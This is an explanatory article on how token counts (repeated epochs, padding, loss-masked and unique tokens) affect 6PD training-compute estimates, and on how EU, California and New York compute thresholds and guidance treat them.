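# How tokens are counted in reported AI training compute

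## How a token count becomes a training compute figure

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

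Researchers use training compute totals to compare models and to forecast how well a larger one will perform, and legislators use them to set thresholds above which developers take on extra duties. Very often the total is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens in its training, and then by six. But a single training run can have several token counts, and they can differ widely.

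### Tokens, parameters and passes

A token is the unit a model processes. In text, it is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark; in other material, it can be a patch of an image or a slice of sound or video. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper behind the usual compute formula, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues counted 22.9 billion tokens in 16.2 billion words, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

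P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model (some sources write N). Before training, their values are close to random. A language model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its parameters and passes the result to the next layer, and the final layer produces a prediction. The loss measures how wrong that prediction was. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training software uses these results to adjust all the parameters slightly.

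Developers don't do this one token at a time. They send a batch through together, meaning many sequences of tokens side by side, and adjust the parameters once per batch. Each adjustment is a step. In the standard run of Kaplan and colleagues a batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, and a run lasted 250,000 steps. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. (Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of training compute, is something else.)

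### Where the six comes from

For each token in the forward pass, the model multiplies a parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a *dense* transformer uses every parameter on every token. A forward pass therefore takes about 2P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI warns that some software counts the multiplication and the addition as a single operation, which would halve the result regardless of how tokens are counted.

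The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because it calculates two derivatives for each parameter. In *Lecture 17* of a University of Washington course, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) write these as dL/dw and dL/dh, where L is the loss, w the parameter and h the number that the parameter multiplies. The training software uses the first to adjust the parameter and passes the second back to the earlier layers, where it is needed to calculate their adjustments. Each derivative takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6.

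The same result holds for whole layers. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it from matrices, the rectangular tables in which a model's parameters sit. A matrix with m rows and n columns holds m × n parameters. Multiplying t tokens by it takes 2 × t × m × n operations. Each of the two backward calculations is another matrix multiplication of exactly that size, so the sum is 6 × t × m × n, or six times tokens times parameters. Adding up all layers and all batches gives the 6PD formula:

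C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute and D is the number of processed tokens, meaning all token positions that pass through the model in training, with repeats counted each time.

The factor of six is an approximation. If a developer freezes a parameter, so that training no longer changes it, the first backward calculation drops out and the count falls from six operations per token to four. The formula also omits the operations that adjust the parameters, but these are negligible because they happen only once per step. With half a million tokens in a batch, each parameter takes part in about three million operations before its next adjustment, which adds only a handful more.

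P also depends on which parameters one counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, a table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, because a lookup involves no multiplication. Leaving out the embeddings makes a noticeable difference for a small model. The first transformer, from 2017, had about 210 million parameters, 62 million of them in embeddings, and its training took 300,000 steps with 25,000 tokens in each batch. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives 9.5 × 10^18 with the embeddings in P and 6.7 × 10^18 without them. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the embeddings are too small a share to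 matter.

The formula also leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same sequence. These comparisons use no parameters, and the compute they need per token grows with the length of the sequence. According to the textbook, they need as much compute as everything else together once the sequence length is eight times the model's width, the number of values that represent one token. For a width of about 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens, and most training uses shorter sequences. About 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training used sequences of 131,000 tokens, and the rest used mostly sequences of about 8,000. For this model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

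The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers 6PD as one way to estimate compute. A footnote is meant to rule out cases where attention matters, but it seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of *parameters* to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, whereas Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, compared that twelfth with the model's *width*. A model with a billion parameters therefore meets the Commission's condition even with a context of a million tokens, where attention would make up most of the arithmetic.

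For a given model, six and P are fixed, so the compute estimate is proportional to D, the number of tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) replaces the six with an unspecified constant, but compute is still proportional to tokens. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting only half of those tokens would give 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the same run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calculates compute as six times parameters times tokens.

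### Several token counts for one run

Authors use D to mean different things, which makes the formula ambiguous. Kaplan and colleagues used D for the size of the dataset, but they wrote their compute formula as 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size and S is the number of steps. Their compute figure is therefore based on the tokens the model processed. In their standard run, about half a million tokens per batch over 250,000 steps makes 131 billion processed tokens, while the training text, excluding what they set aside for testing, came to about 22 billion. The model went over its data almost six times. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the formula as 6PD in its guide to transformer arithmetic and defines D as "the dataset size, in tokens". Taking that definition literally would put Kaplan's run at about a sixth of its actual compute.

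Using separate symbols for training tokens and unique tokens is clearer. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the training tokens, D, from the unique tokens, which are the tokens in the training data counted once each, however often the model sees them. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs, then D = R × U, as long as every position in the batch holds real data.

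Often some positions don't. An invented dataset of three very short texts is enough to show the possibilities, if every word and every punctuation mark is one token:

- "The cat sat." (4 tokens)
- "Is it raining? Yes." (6 tokens)
- "Dogs bark." (3 tokens)

The three texts contain 13 unique tokens in total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 parameters on them for two epochs, with all three texts in one batch. The rows of a batch must have the same length, so the developer adds two empty positions, called padding, to the first row and three to the third. Each epoch therefore sends 18 positions through the model instead of 13.

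Suppose also that the second text is there to teach the model to answer questions. The developer loss-masks the question's four tokens so that the model learns to produce the answer, "Yes.", and not the question. The model still processes the masked tokens, but its predictions of them do not count toward the loss. The first token of each of the other two texts does not count either, because there is no earlier token to predict it from. That leaves three tokens to predict in the first text, two in the second and two in the third, or seven per epoch.

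| What "the number of tokens" can mean | Count over the run | Compute by the formula (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (U) | 13 | 78,000 |
| Tokens the model is trained to predict | 14 | 84,000 |
| Processed tokens without padding | 26 | 156,000 |
| All positions, padding included | 36 | 216,000 |

The largest figure is 2.8 times the smallest, though the arithmetic in every row is correct. Because the example is tiny, it exaggerates the share of padding and masking. It does not exaggerate the repeats, since Kaplan and colleagues used more than two epochs.

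Images add another possible token count. Many models that accept pictures have an encoder, which processes the image first, and a backbone, the main language model, which receives the encoder's outputs along with the text. Suppose the developer adds one small picture to the dataset, the encoder cuts it into 16 patches, and the software merges every four encoder outputs into one backbone token. Over two epochs, the picture adds 32 tokens if one counts patches and 8 if one counts backbone tokens. Neither number works well in 6PD, because the formula takes only one P and one D, while the patches pass through the encoder's parameters and the merged tokens pass through the backbone's.

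### The legal thresholds

Readers can often work out which token count a research paper uses. Ambiguity matters more when a law sets a compute threshold, because the developer's own figure can decide which rules apply.

The EU has the lowest of the current compute thresholds. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act, which is that its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is still excluded, however much compute its training used. The developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, though some of these requirements are relaxed for open-source releases.

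The second threshold, in Article 51 of the Act itself, is 10^25 FLOP. A model whose training took more than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but the rules for general-purpose models apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold for frontier models, 10^26 operations.

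The European Commission counts compute more narrowly for its 10^23 criterion than for its 10^25 threshold. For 10^23, it counts the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For 10^25, it counts cumulative compute, which also includes, for example, generating synthetic training text that the developer keeps private. Generating text uses only forward passes, so by the derivation above each generated token requires about 2P operations, where P is the size of the model generating the text.

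The choice of token count matters most when a model is close to a regulatory threshold. One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. With half the tokens, it would come to 0.8 × 10^23 FLOP and miss the criterion. Llama 3.1 405B is further from the thresholds. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so its token count would have to fall by almost three-quarters to bring it below the systemic-risk threshold. To reach the American threshold, a dense model of its size would need about 41 trillion tokens, compared with the roughly 16 trillion that the estimate implies.

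## Three views of which tokens should count

No regulator or industry body seems to have published detailed rules for counting tokens. Several have published views on counting training compute, but they differ on what to include. Some would count every operation the hardware performs, some would count only operations that make the model more capable, and some would let developers choose a method as long as they document it.

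Most of this debate is about operations, so readers often have to infer what it means for tokens. The camps largely agree that repeated passes over the same data count, but they disagree about whether padding does.

### Counting everything the hardware does

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a broad count. They propose seven principles for laws that impose duties based on a model's cost or compute. The main one is that a developer should count all the compute it uses to develop the finished system, including operations that were not needed in theory.

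Casper and colleagues give multiplication by zero as an example of such operations. Dropout, a common training technique, randomly sets some of a model's values to zero. Other techniques keep many values at zero throughout, which engineers call sparsity. The computer could in theory skip multiplying by zero, since the result is known in advance. In practice the hardware often does the multiplication anyway, and Casper and colleagues would count it. They add that developers often use these techniques to improve the model's performance.

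Casper and colleagues favor a broad count mainly because a narrow one is easy to game. A developer who wants to stay below a threshold has an incentive to find activities to leave out. They are most worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. They say the widely quoted $6 million budget of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, leaves out the compute spent on DeepSeek-R1, from which DeepSeek partly distilled V3.

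The other six principles limit the count or help to enforce it:

- Developers may leave out the compute behind open resources that they obtained for free. A regulator might still count resources that the same developer released shortly before, since otherwise it could publish a half-trained model and start again from zero.
- They may leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data.
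- They may use reasonable estimates where they cannot get exact figures.
- They must submit an itemised report that auditors can check, with a calculation for each activity and a justification for each exemption.
- Cost and compute should have separate thresholds. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer could otherwise switch between them to stay under a single limit.
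- Regulators should update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

Casper and colleagues don't discuss padding or epochs, but their view fairly clearly implies that tokens count again in every epoch, since training on the same data six times takes about six times as many operations as training on it once. Padding also counts unless the software skips it, because the hardware runs a padding position through the model's layers like any other position.

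Their argument is weaker for padding than for dropout, because dropout can improve the model, whereas padding only makes the rows of a batch equally long. They can still argue that the hardware processed the padding and that developers could abuse an exemption. If developers could subtract padding, a regulator would have to check how much there was, probably from the developer's own records.

Epoch AI also counts repeated passes, but it does so to compare models in a database, not to stop developers from avoiding a law. It generally calculates the operations in one pass and multiplies them by the number of passes over the data. For language models, this gives 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs. "Training examples" has to mean the tokens in the dataset, each counted once, because epochs are a separate factor. The formula is 6PD with D written as R × U, which makes it hard to mistake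 the size of the dataset for the number of processed tokens.

Epoch AI's guide has no rule for padding in batches of text. When a paper gives only the batch size and the number of steps, the estimate includes padding if the batch size does.

### Counting only what makes the model more capable

A broad count can give different totals for identical models. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same data. The backward pass uses activations, the intermediate values that the model calculated during the forward pass. One developer has enough memory to store them all, while the other discards them and recalculates them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them takes one more forward pass per token, or about 2P extra operations, which raises the total from 6PD to 8PD. The second developer's model is then counted as using a third more compute, which might put it over a threshold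 that the first model doesn't reach.

The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers. The Forum accepts compute thresholds because compute is a useful stand-in for capability until something better exists. Recalculating activations saves memory but doesn't improve capability, so the Forum excludes it from the count.

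The Forum also leaves out discarded branches, which are versions of a model that the developer tries and then abandons. Its slightly different reason is that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from these branches, even though the developer may well have learned something from them.

The Forum recommends treating all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. It either includes an operation in the total or leaves it out, without weighting it by usefulness.

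The Forum's brief doesn't mention tokens, padding or epochs, but we can infer a test from its argument about recomputation: would the finished model be the same without the operation?

- **Padding** could go without changing the model, provided that the software stops real tokens from attending to it and leaves its predictions out of the loss. By this test it should not count.
- **Repeated passes** should count. Each pass adjusts the parameters again, so leaving one out would produce a different model.
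- **Loss-masked tokens** should usually count as well. In the earlier example, the model reads "Is it raining?" in order to predict "Yes." Without the question, it would learn something else.

The Forum excludes recomputation because it adds no capability. That reasoning doesn't justify excluding a pass that adds a little, such as a tenth pass over the same text. A rule excluding such passes would also be hard to apply, because the developer would not know until afterwards which passes had been worth counting.

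Casper and colleagues object to both of the Forum's exclusions, recomputation and discarded branches, which they list among those that would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. The objection seems stronger for branches, because a developer has to decide which experiments belonged to the final model and has an interest in the answer. Recomputation involves less judgement, and the 6PD formula leaves it out anyway.

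Multiplications by zero are harder to classify, because they add nothing themselves but may be part of a technique that improves the model. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, consider a form of sparsity that sets half the parameters to zero in a regular pattern, and they would count only the operations on the other half. If the chip skips the zeros, as some can, Casper and colleagues would have nothing extra to count. If the chip performs those multiplications, Casper and colleagues would count them too, so the two approaches would give different totals for the same run.

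### Has anyone proposed counting unique tokens?

Nobody seems to have proposed using unique tokens in the compute formula. The closest examples are loosely worded definitions, such as EleutherAI's definition of D as the size of the dataset. Writers who define D this way may be assuming a single epoch, in which case the number of unique tokens equals the number of tokens processed.

Nobody defends using unique tokens (U) in the compute formula, because a second epoch takes as much compute as the first but adds no unique tokens, so the formula would leave out its compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the usual formula as a direct trade-off in which a developer with a given amount of compute can have more parameters or more training tokens. This trade-off holds only if D, the formula's token count, means processed tokens.

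The number of unique tokens may still help predict capability, since a model trained on more varied text may learn more. But that is a reason for a separate threshold on data. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission decided against separate thresholds for model size and data size because compute combines the two in one number that is reasonably easy to estimate.

### Letting developers choose a method

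The Forum also recommends choosing a method of calculating compute to suit the context. A developer can put the details of the model into a formula, or multiply the number of days its chips ran by their peak speed. The Forum regards the formula as more precise and often preferable. Chips rarely run at peak speed, so the second method tends to overestimate compute, but it is good enough to show that a small model is far below a threshold. The developer can then use the formula only for models that might be close. The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring embeddings.

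The Commission's guidelines give developers more freedom, allowing any method that a developer judges, to the best of its ability, to be accurate to within 30%. The developer must document the method, its assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for example when a developer makes the estimate before training is complete.

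This freedom has practical advantages. A developer that has to notify the Commission in advance may not yet know how much padding its batches will contain. A model trained on video may have no obvious equivalent of a text token. Training methods also change faster than official guidance, so a detailed token rule could soon be out of date.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, note that there is no standard way to measure training compute and suggest following the Forum. But they consider the exact details "not critical", because the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold each year. At that rate it doubles every six months, so a factor-of-two disagreement about a figure is equivalent to six months of growth. This argument is reasonable if a threshold is a rough first filter, which is how Heim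 and Koessler want regulators to use it. It is less helpful to a developer whose model is close to the threshold, because the presumption of systemic risk either applies or doesn't.

The larger problem is that a 30% margin doesn't specify which quantity to estimate. If one developer includes padding and another leaves it out, both can be exactly right about the quantity they have in mind. Heim and Koessler's own paper defines training compute in one place as the operations a computer "needs to perform" to train the model, and in another as the operations "executed in total". Only the second definition includes operations on padding, since the computer executes them but doesn't need them to train the model.

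Developers who can choose their own method therefore still need a fixed definition of what to measure. Casper and colleagues similarly accept reasonable estimates but reject context-dependent calculation, because developers could use it to game the count.

Good documentation might show which tokens a developer counted. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has fields for the amount of training compute, the method used to determine it, and the size of the training data. The developer defines the unit for data size, such as tokens, documents, images, hours of video or frames. A sample answer in the form describes a single epoch of pre-training followed by ten epochs on human preferences.

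A developer that followed this sample and counted its data in tokens would give both U and R to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office could multiply them to get the number of processed tokens, excluding padding, and compare that number with the reported compute. It still wouldn't know how much padding there was, because the form has no field for it.

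### What the Commission's annex leaves open

An annex to the Commission's guidelines defines what developers should estimate. It does not mention padding or loss-masking, but three of its phrases are relevant to whether such tokens count, and they do not all support the same answer.

| Wording in the annex | Repeated passes | Padding | Loss-masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "total number of training tokens used for training" (the definition of D) | Count | Unclear | Probably count |
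| Compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" | Count | Probably does not count | Count if later predictions depend on them |
| Number of full passes × operations per full pass | Count | Counts if a pass means a whole batch | Count |

In the draft the European Commission (2025) opened for consultation in April 2025, D was the number of "training examples". That term could also mean a whole document or a picture with its caption, so the Commission explained in a footnote that for text an example corresponds to a token. In the final version, from July, it wrote "training tokens" and dropped the footnote. It also limited the formula to some dense language models, whereas the draft had offered it for large transformers in general, which would have included many models that process images.

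The main part of the Commission's final guidelines still uses the old wording, describing compute as combining the number of parameters with the number of "training examples". Erben and colleagues are similarly inconsistent, labelling D "training examples" in their equation but calling it "training tokens" in the text. In an annex they write "training tokens processed", which is the clearest of the three terms because a model can process the same token many times.

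"Used for training" is less clear. A token that a model reads a hundred times could count as one token or a hundred. The Commission counts the repeats in an example, where it multiplies the tokens in a dataset by 164 epochs to get the number of training tokens. It gives no such example for padding. A developer could argue that a filler position isn't a training token because it doesn't come from the training data.

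Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, don't settle which tokens should count. They give the compute as about six operations per parameter "per training token", but they define D as the size of the dataset.

The Commission's definition of training compute includes the phrase about parameter updates, and compute that fits that definition counts towards both EU thresholds. Repeated passes clearly qualify, because each pass updates the parameters.

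Padding probably doesn't qualify. If the software masks it properly, the parameters change exactly as they would have without it. The word "directly" makes it less natural to count padding on the grounds that the hardware processes the batch as a block and the whole block was necessary for the update.

The third phrase supports the opposite reading. The Commission's general formula multiplies the number of full passes (forward and backward) by the number of operations per full pass. It doesn't specify whether a full pass covers a token, a text or a whole batch.

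In the toy dataset from the previous section, a batch has 18 positions, 5 of them padding. Two calculations follow the annex but give different totals for the two epochs. If a full pass is one batch, the total is 216,000 operations. If D means real tokens only, 6PD gives 156,000.

The general formula is also slightly inconsistent. The text calls for the number of full passes, while the equation uses the number of *forward* passes. These are usually the same, but if the developer recomputes activations, some forward passes happen twice, and the equation taken literally would count both. Elsewhere in the annex, the Commission lists recomputation among the things developers need not include.

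That list is the closest the Commission comes to the Forum's position. It also includes evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It includes the training of the teacher models used in distillation, too. Casper and colleagues had praised the draft for counting these, so the final version moved away from their position on this point.

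The Commission doesn't follow the Forum on every point, though. A developer that generates 100 pieces of private synthetic text and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100 towards the systemic-risk threshold, because it could not have selected the ten without the rest.

The list of exclusions doesn't mention padding, but the list only gives examples, so the omission is weak evidence that padding counts. A developer could argue that padding should be excluded like recomputation, since both result from fitting the work onto the hardware. A regulator could reply that the Commission named recomputation as an exclusion and could have named padding too.

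Excluding padding seems to be the better reading. The parameter-update phrase is in the part of the annex on what to estimate, while both formulas are in the part on how to estimate it. When a method of estimation conflicts with the definition of what it estimates, the definition should prevail. But the question is open, and a developer that included padding and documented it would hardly be doing anything wrong.

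### The rules in 2026

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission says it will base its enforcement, including fines, on the guidelines, so a developer that chooses another reading risks enforcement action.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and it may amend or withdraw them. It had apparently done neither by the end of April 2026, when the Danish version of its download page, the European Commission's *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), still offered only the July 2025 text. The AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions, which explain how compute thresholds relate to the classification of systemic risk, according to CADE's *European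 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The Commission could settle which tokens count by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows it to set out measurement and calculation methods this way. Without such an act, developers are asked to describe their own method in the documentation form.

California and New York set their thresholds in operations, so neither threshold depends on how a token is defined. Token counts matter when a developer estimates its operations with a formula such as 6PD, which raises the same questions about padding as in Europe.

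### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of a threshold. If it is meant to measure a developer's effort, padding belongs in the total, and if it is meant to measure capability, padding does not. Evidence can't settle that choice. But it can show how much depends on it, and there are several factual questions on which the answer turns:

- How much does a model still learn from text it has already seen? If repeated passes are nearly as useful as new text, counting effort and counting capability give much the same result. If they soon become useless, the two come apart.
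- How much padding do real training runs contain? Developers can avoid most of it by packing several documents into one sequence. If nearly all of them do, the argument about padding concerns very few operations.
- Which positions affect the parameters? A token without a prediction of its own can still influence the predictions that follow it.
- How many units do the encoder and the backbone each process when the input is an image, a recording or a video?
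- Could a narrow definition lower a reported figure by more than the permitted margin, and would records of chip use reveal it? If the effect is small or easy to detect, letting developers choose does little harm. If a developer could halve its figure without anyone noticing, Casper and colleagues are right to want a stricter rule.

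## Whether repeated passes over the same data count

In one worked example in the EU guidelines, a model exceeds the compute criterion for a general-purpose model only if repeated passes count. The European Commission describes Model G as a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. That makes about 10 trillion processed tokens, and 6PD gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the criterion of 10^23. Counting only the 61 billion unique tokens would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundredth of the criterion.

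Model G is one of eight small models that the Commission used to justify setting the criterion at 10^23 FLOP. The other seven took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Model G's training compute is similar only if repeated passes over its data count.

The Commission doesn't name the eight models, but Model G is probably Meena, a chatbot that Google described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Like Model G, Meena has 2.6 billion parameters, and it trained on about 40 billion words of social media conversations. If this is the same text, 61 billion tokens is about 1.5 per word, slightly more than the 1.4 that Kaplan and colleagues counted in their text. The higher ratio is plausible because Meena's tokenizer had a vocabulary of only about 8,000 pieces, and a smaller vocabulary splits words into more pieces. The match is good evidence that Model G is Meena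 but doesn't prove it, and the calculation is the same either way.

### Why a repeat costs as much as a fresh token

A second pass over a text takes as many operations as the first. The model can't reuse its earlier calculations, because training has changed the parameters since then and the intermediate values have changed with them. Each token again needs about six operations per parameter. (A frozen network is an exception. Its outputs never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them.)

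In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) write training compute as 6 × P × R × U. They treat a run that repeats its data as equal in compute to one that trains a model of the same size on the same total number of tokens, all of them fresh.

### How dataset size gets into the formula

People can easily count only unique tokens by mistake, because "training data size" often means unique data. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, defines it as the number of distinct examples, however often the model sees them. In the accompanying text's analogy, someone who learns bird species from 100 different photos has a training data size of 100, even if they review the photos several times.

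This is a sensible way to measure how much material a model had to learn from. But a reader who multiplies the figure by six and by the number of parameters gets the compute for only one epoch. Our World in Data also gives the unit for language models as tokens in one place and words in another. At 1.4 tokens per word, treating a word count as a token count would lower a compute estimate by more than a quarter.

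Epoch AI's database has a separate field for epochs, so a reader can often correct for repeats when that field is filled in. The record for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, lists one epoch over 2 trillion tokens, and hence 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But Epoch AI has filled in the number of epochs for only 22% of the 3,731 models in the database, compared with 64% for the number of parameters. An empty field doesn't mean that the model was trained for only one pass over the data.

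The training data size in the EU's model documentation form also most naturally means the amount of unique data, so it doesn't account for repeated passes unless the developer adds the number of epochs.

### Repeating only part of the data

A single epoch count often doesn't describe a whole training run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* that when training data comes from several sources, a model may see the better documents as many as 30 times and the poorer ones only once.

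Chai and Xiong give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose a share f of the processed tokens comes from a subset that the model sees R times, and the rest is fresh. The fresh part contributes (1 − f) × D unique tokens. The subset contributes f × D processed tokens but only f × D / R unique ones. Adding the two gives:

U = D × (1 − f + f/R)

Yang and colleagues trained a model on existing documents and on related ones written by another language model. One run processed 200 billion tokens, of which 75 billion were synthetic tokens seen once and 125 billion came from 10 billion real tokens seen 12.5 times. So f is 0.625, R is 12.5 and U is 85 billion.

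Someone who knew only the figures of 85 billion unique tokens and "12.5 epochs" might multiply them and get over a trillion processed tokens, which is five times the true number, while counting only the unique tokens would give less than half of it.

The formula also limits the gap between the two counts, because U can't fall below (1 − f) × D however often the subset repeats. If half of the processed tokens are fresh, leaving out repeats can at most halve the compute estimate. A gap as large as Model G's is possible only if nearly all the processed tokens are repeats.

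When a dataset has many subsets, each repeated a different number of times, it is easier to count processed tokens by multiplying the batch size by the number of steps than by tracking epochs. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with batches of 49,152 tokens for 800,000 steps, which makes 39.3 billion processed tokens. Their smallest dataset had 60 million unique tokens, so the model went over it about 655 times.

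Further runs of the experiment used larger datasets, up to 396 million unique tokens, but the total processed in training stayed at 39.3 billion. The largest dataset had more than six times as many unique tokens as the smallest, yet training a model of the same size took practically the same compute on either one.

### What makes a token unique

Processed tokens are fairly easy to define, apart from padding, but unique tokens are harder because someone has to decide when two texts are the same.

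Web text contains many copies and near-copies. Yang and colleagues started from DCLM, a public collection of web text with 4 trillion tokens. Roughly 80% of those tokens were duplicates, and removing them left 769 billion. A model trained once on the full collection would process 4 trillion tokens, and its developer could describe the run as one epoch over 4 trillion unique tokens or as about five epochs over 769 billion.

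If the law counted only unique tokens, a model could fall below the EU criterion. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, of which 769 billion were unique, would be counted at 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10^23.

The number of duplicates also depends on how similar two documents have to be to count as duplicates. Yang and colleagues tested their synthetic documents for near-duplicates by measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.6. A lower cut-off would classify more documents as duplicates and leave fewer unique tokens.

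Rewritten text raises a similar problem. Karmim and colleagues' smallest dataset has 60 million tokens and consists of biographies of 100,000 invented people, with five paraphrases of each. This comes to about 600 tokens per person, so they apparently counted all five paraphrases as unique. Someone counting unique facts might include only one.

Conversely, the tokens can change while the text stays the same. Chai and Xiong tested a tokenizer that splits the text slightly differently each time, so a second epoch presents the same words as partly different tokens. It also produces more tokens than the ordinary tokenizer, which adds compute. It is debatable whether these tokens are unique, as it is when a video generator is trained on the same clip with new noise added. Either way, the model processes them, so they count towards D.

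### What developers disclose

Published token totals often come without the number of epochs. Six of the Commission's eight examples use 6PD, but the Commission states the number of epochs for only one of them, Model G. The other five have token totals between 3.3 and 36 trillion. Their compute figures are right if those totals include any repeated passes, and too low if the totals are dataset sizes and the models trained on the data more than once.

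*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives token totals for two open models released in 2025. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, used 8 trillion tokens in its first stage of training and 3.2 trillion in the next stages. Olmo 3 7B used 5.93 trillion and then 150 billion. SmolLM3's post-training, a further stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, had 37.5 billion tokens, the only figure the paper describes as "unique".

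They then convert the totals into bytes at four bytes per token, so the 8 trillion tokens in the first stage of SmolLM3 become 32 terabytes. If the 8 trillion includes repeats, the dataset was smaller than that. The risk here is mistaking processed tokens for unique tokens, which is the opposite of the usual risk.

| Model or run | Token total | What the source discloses about repeats |
|---|---|---|
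| Llama 2 70B (Epoch AI) | 2 trillion | One epoch |
| Model G (European Commission) | About 10 trillion | 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs |
| The other five 6PD examples (European Commission) | 3.3 to 36 trillion | Nothing |
| SmolLM3 before post-training (Vergara-Browne and colleagues) | 11.2 trillion | Nothing |
| Olmo 3 7B before post-training (Vergara-Browne and colleagues) | 6.08 trillion | Nothing |
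| Synthetic-data run (Yang and colleagues) | 200 billion | 10 billion tokens 12.5 times, 75 billion once |
| Smallest dataset (Karmim and colleagues) | 39.3 billion | 60 million unique tokens |

The entries for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 are based on a secondary source, and the developers' own reports may contain more detail. In this small sample, research papers on training data give the most detail about repeats, probably because interpreting their results requires both counts.

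The omissions could matter for the two open models. By the formula, SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion tokens give about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and Olmo 3 7B comes to about 2.6 × 10^23. Both are above the EU criterion under the Commission's actual rule, provided that the totals are processed tokens. If regulators counted only unique tokens, SmolLM3 would fall below the criterion with fewer than about 5.6 trillion of them, and Olmo 3 7B with fewer than about 2.4 trillion.

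Some repeats happen by accident. If a chip fails or the loss suddenly jumps, the developer may return to a saved copy of the model and process some batches again. The operations between the save and the restart don't affect the final model. The Frontier Model Forum's reasoning would exclude them, while Casper and colleagues' reasoning would include them. A total based on the planned number of steps leaves them out. None of the sources in the table gives a figure for such restarts.

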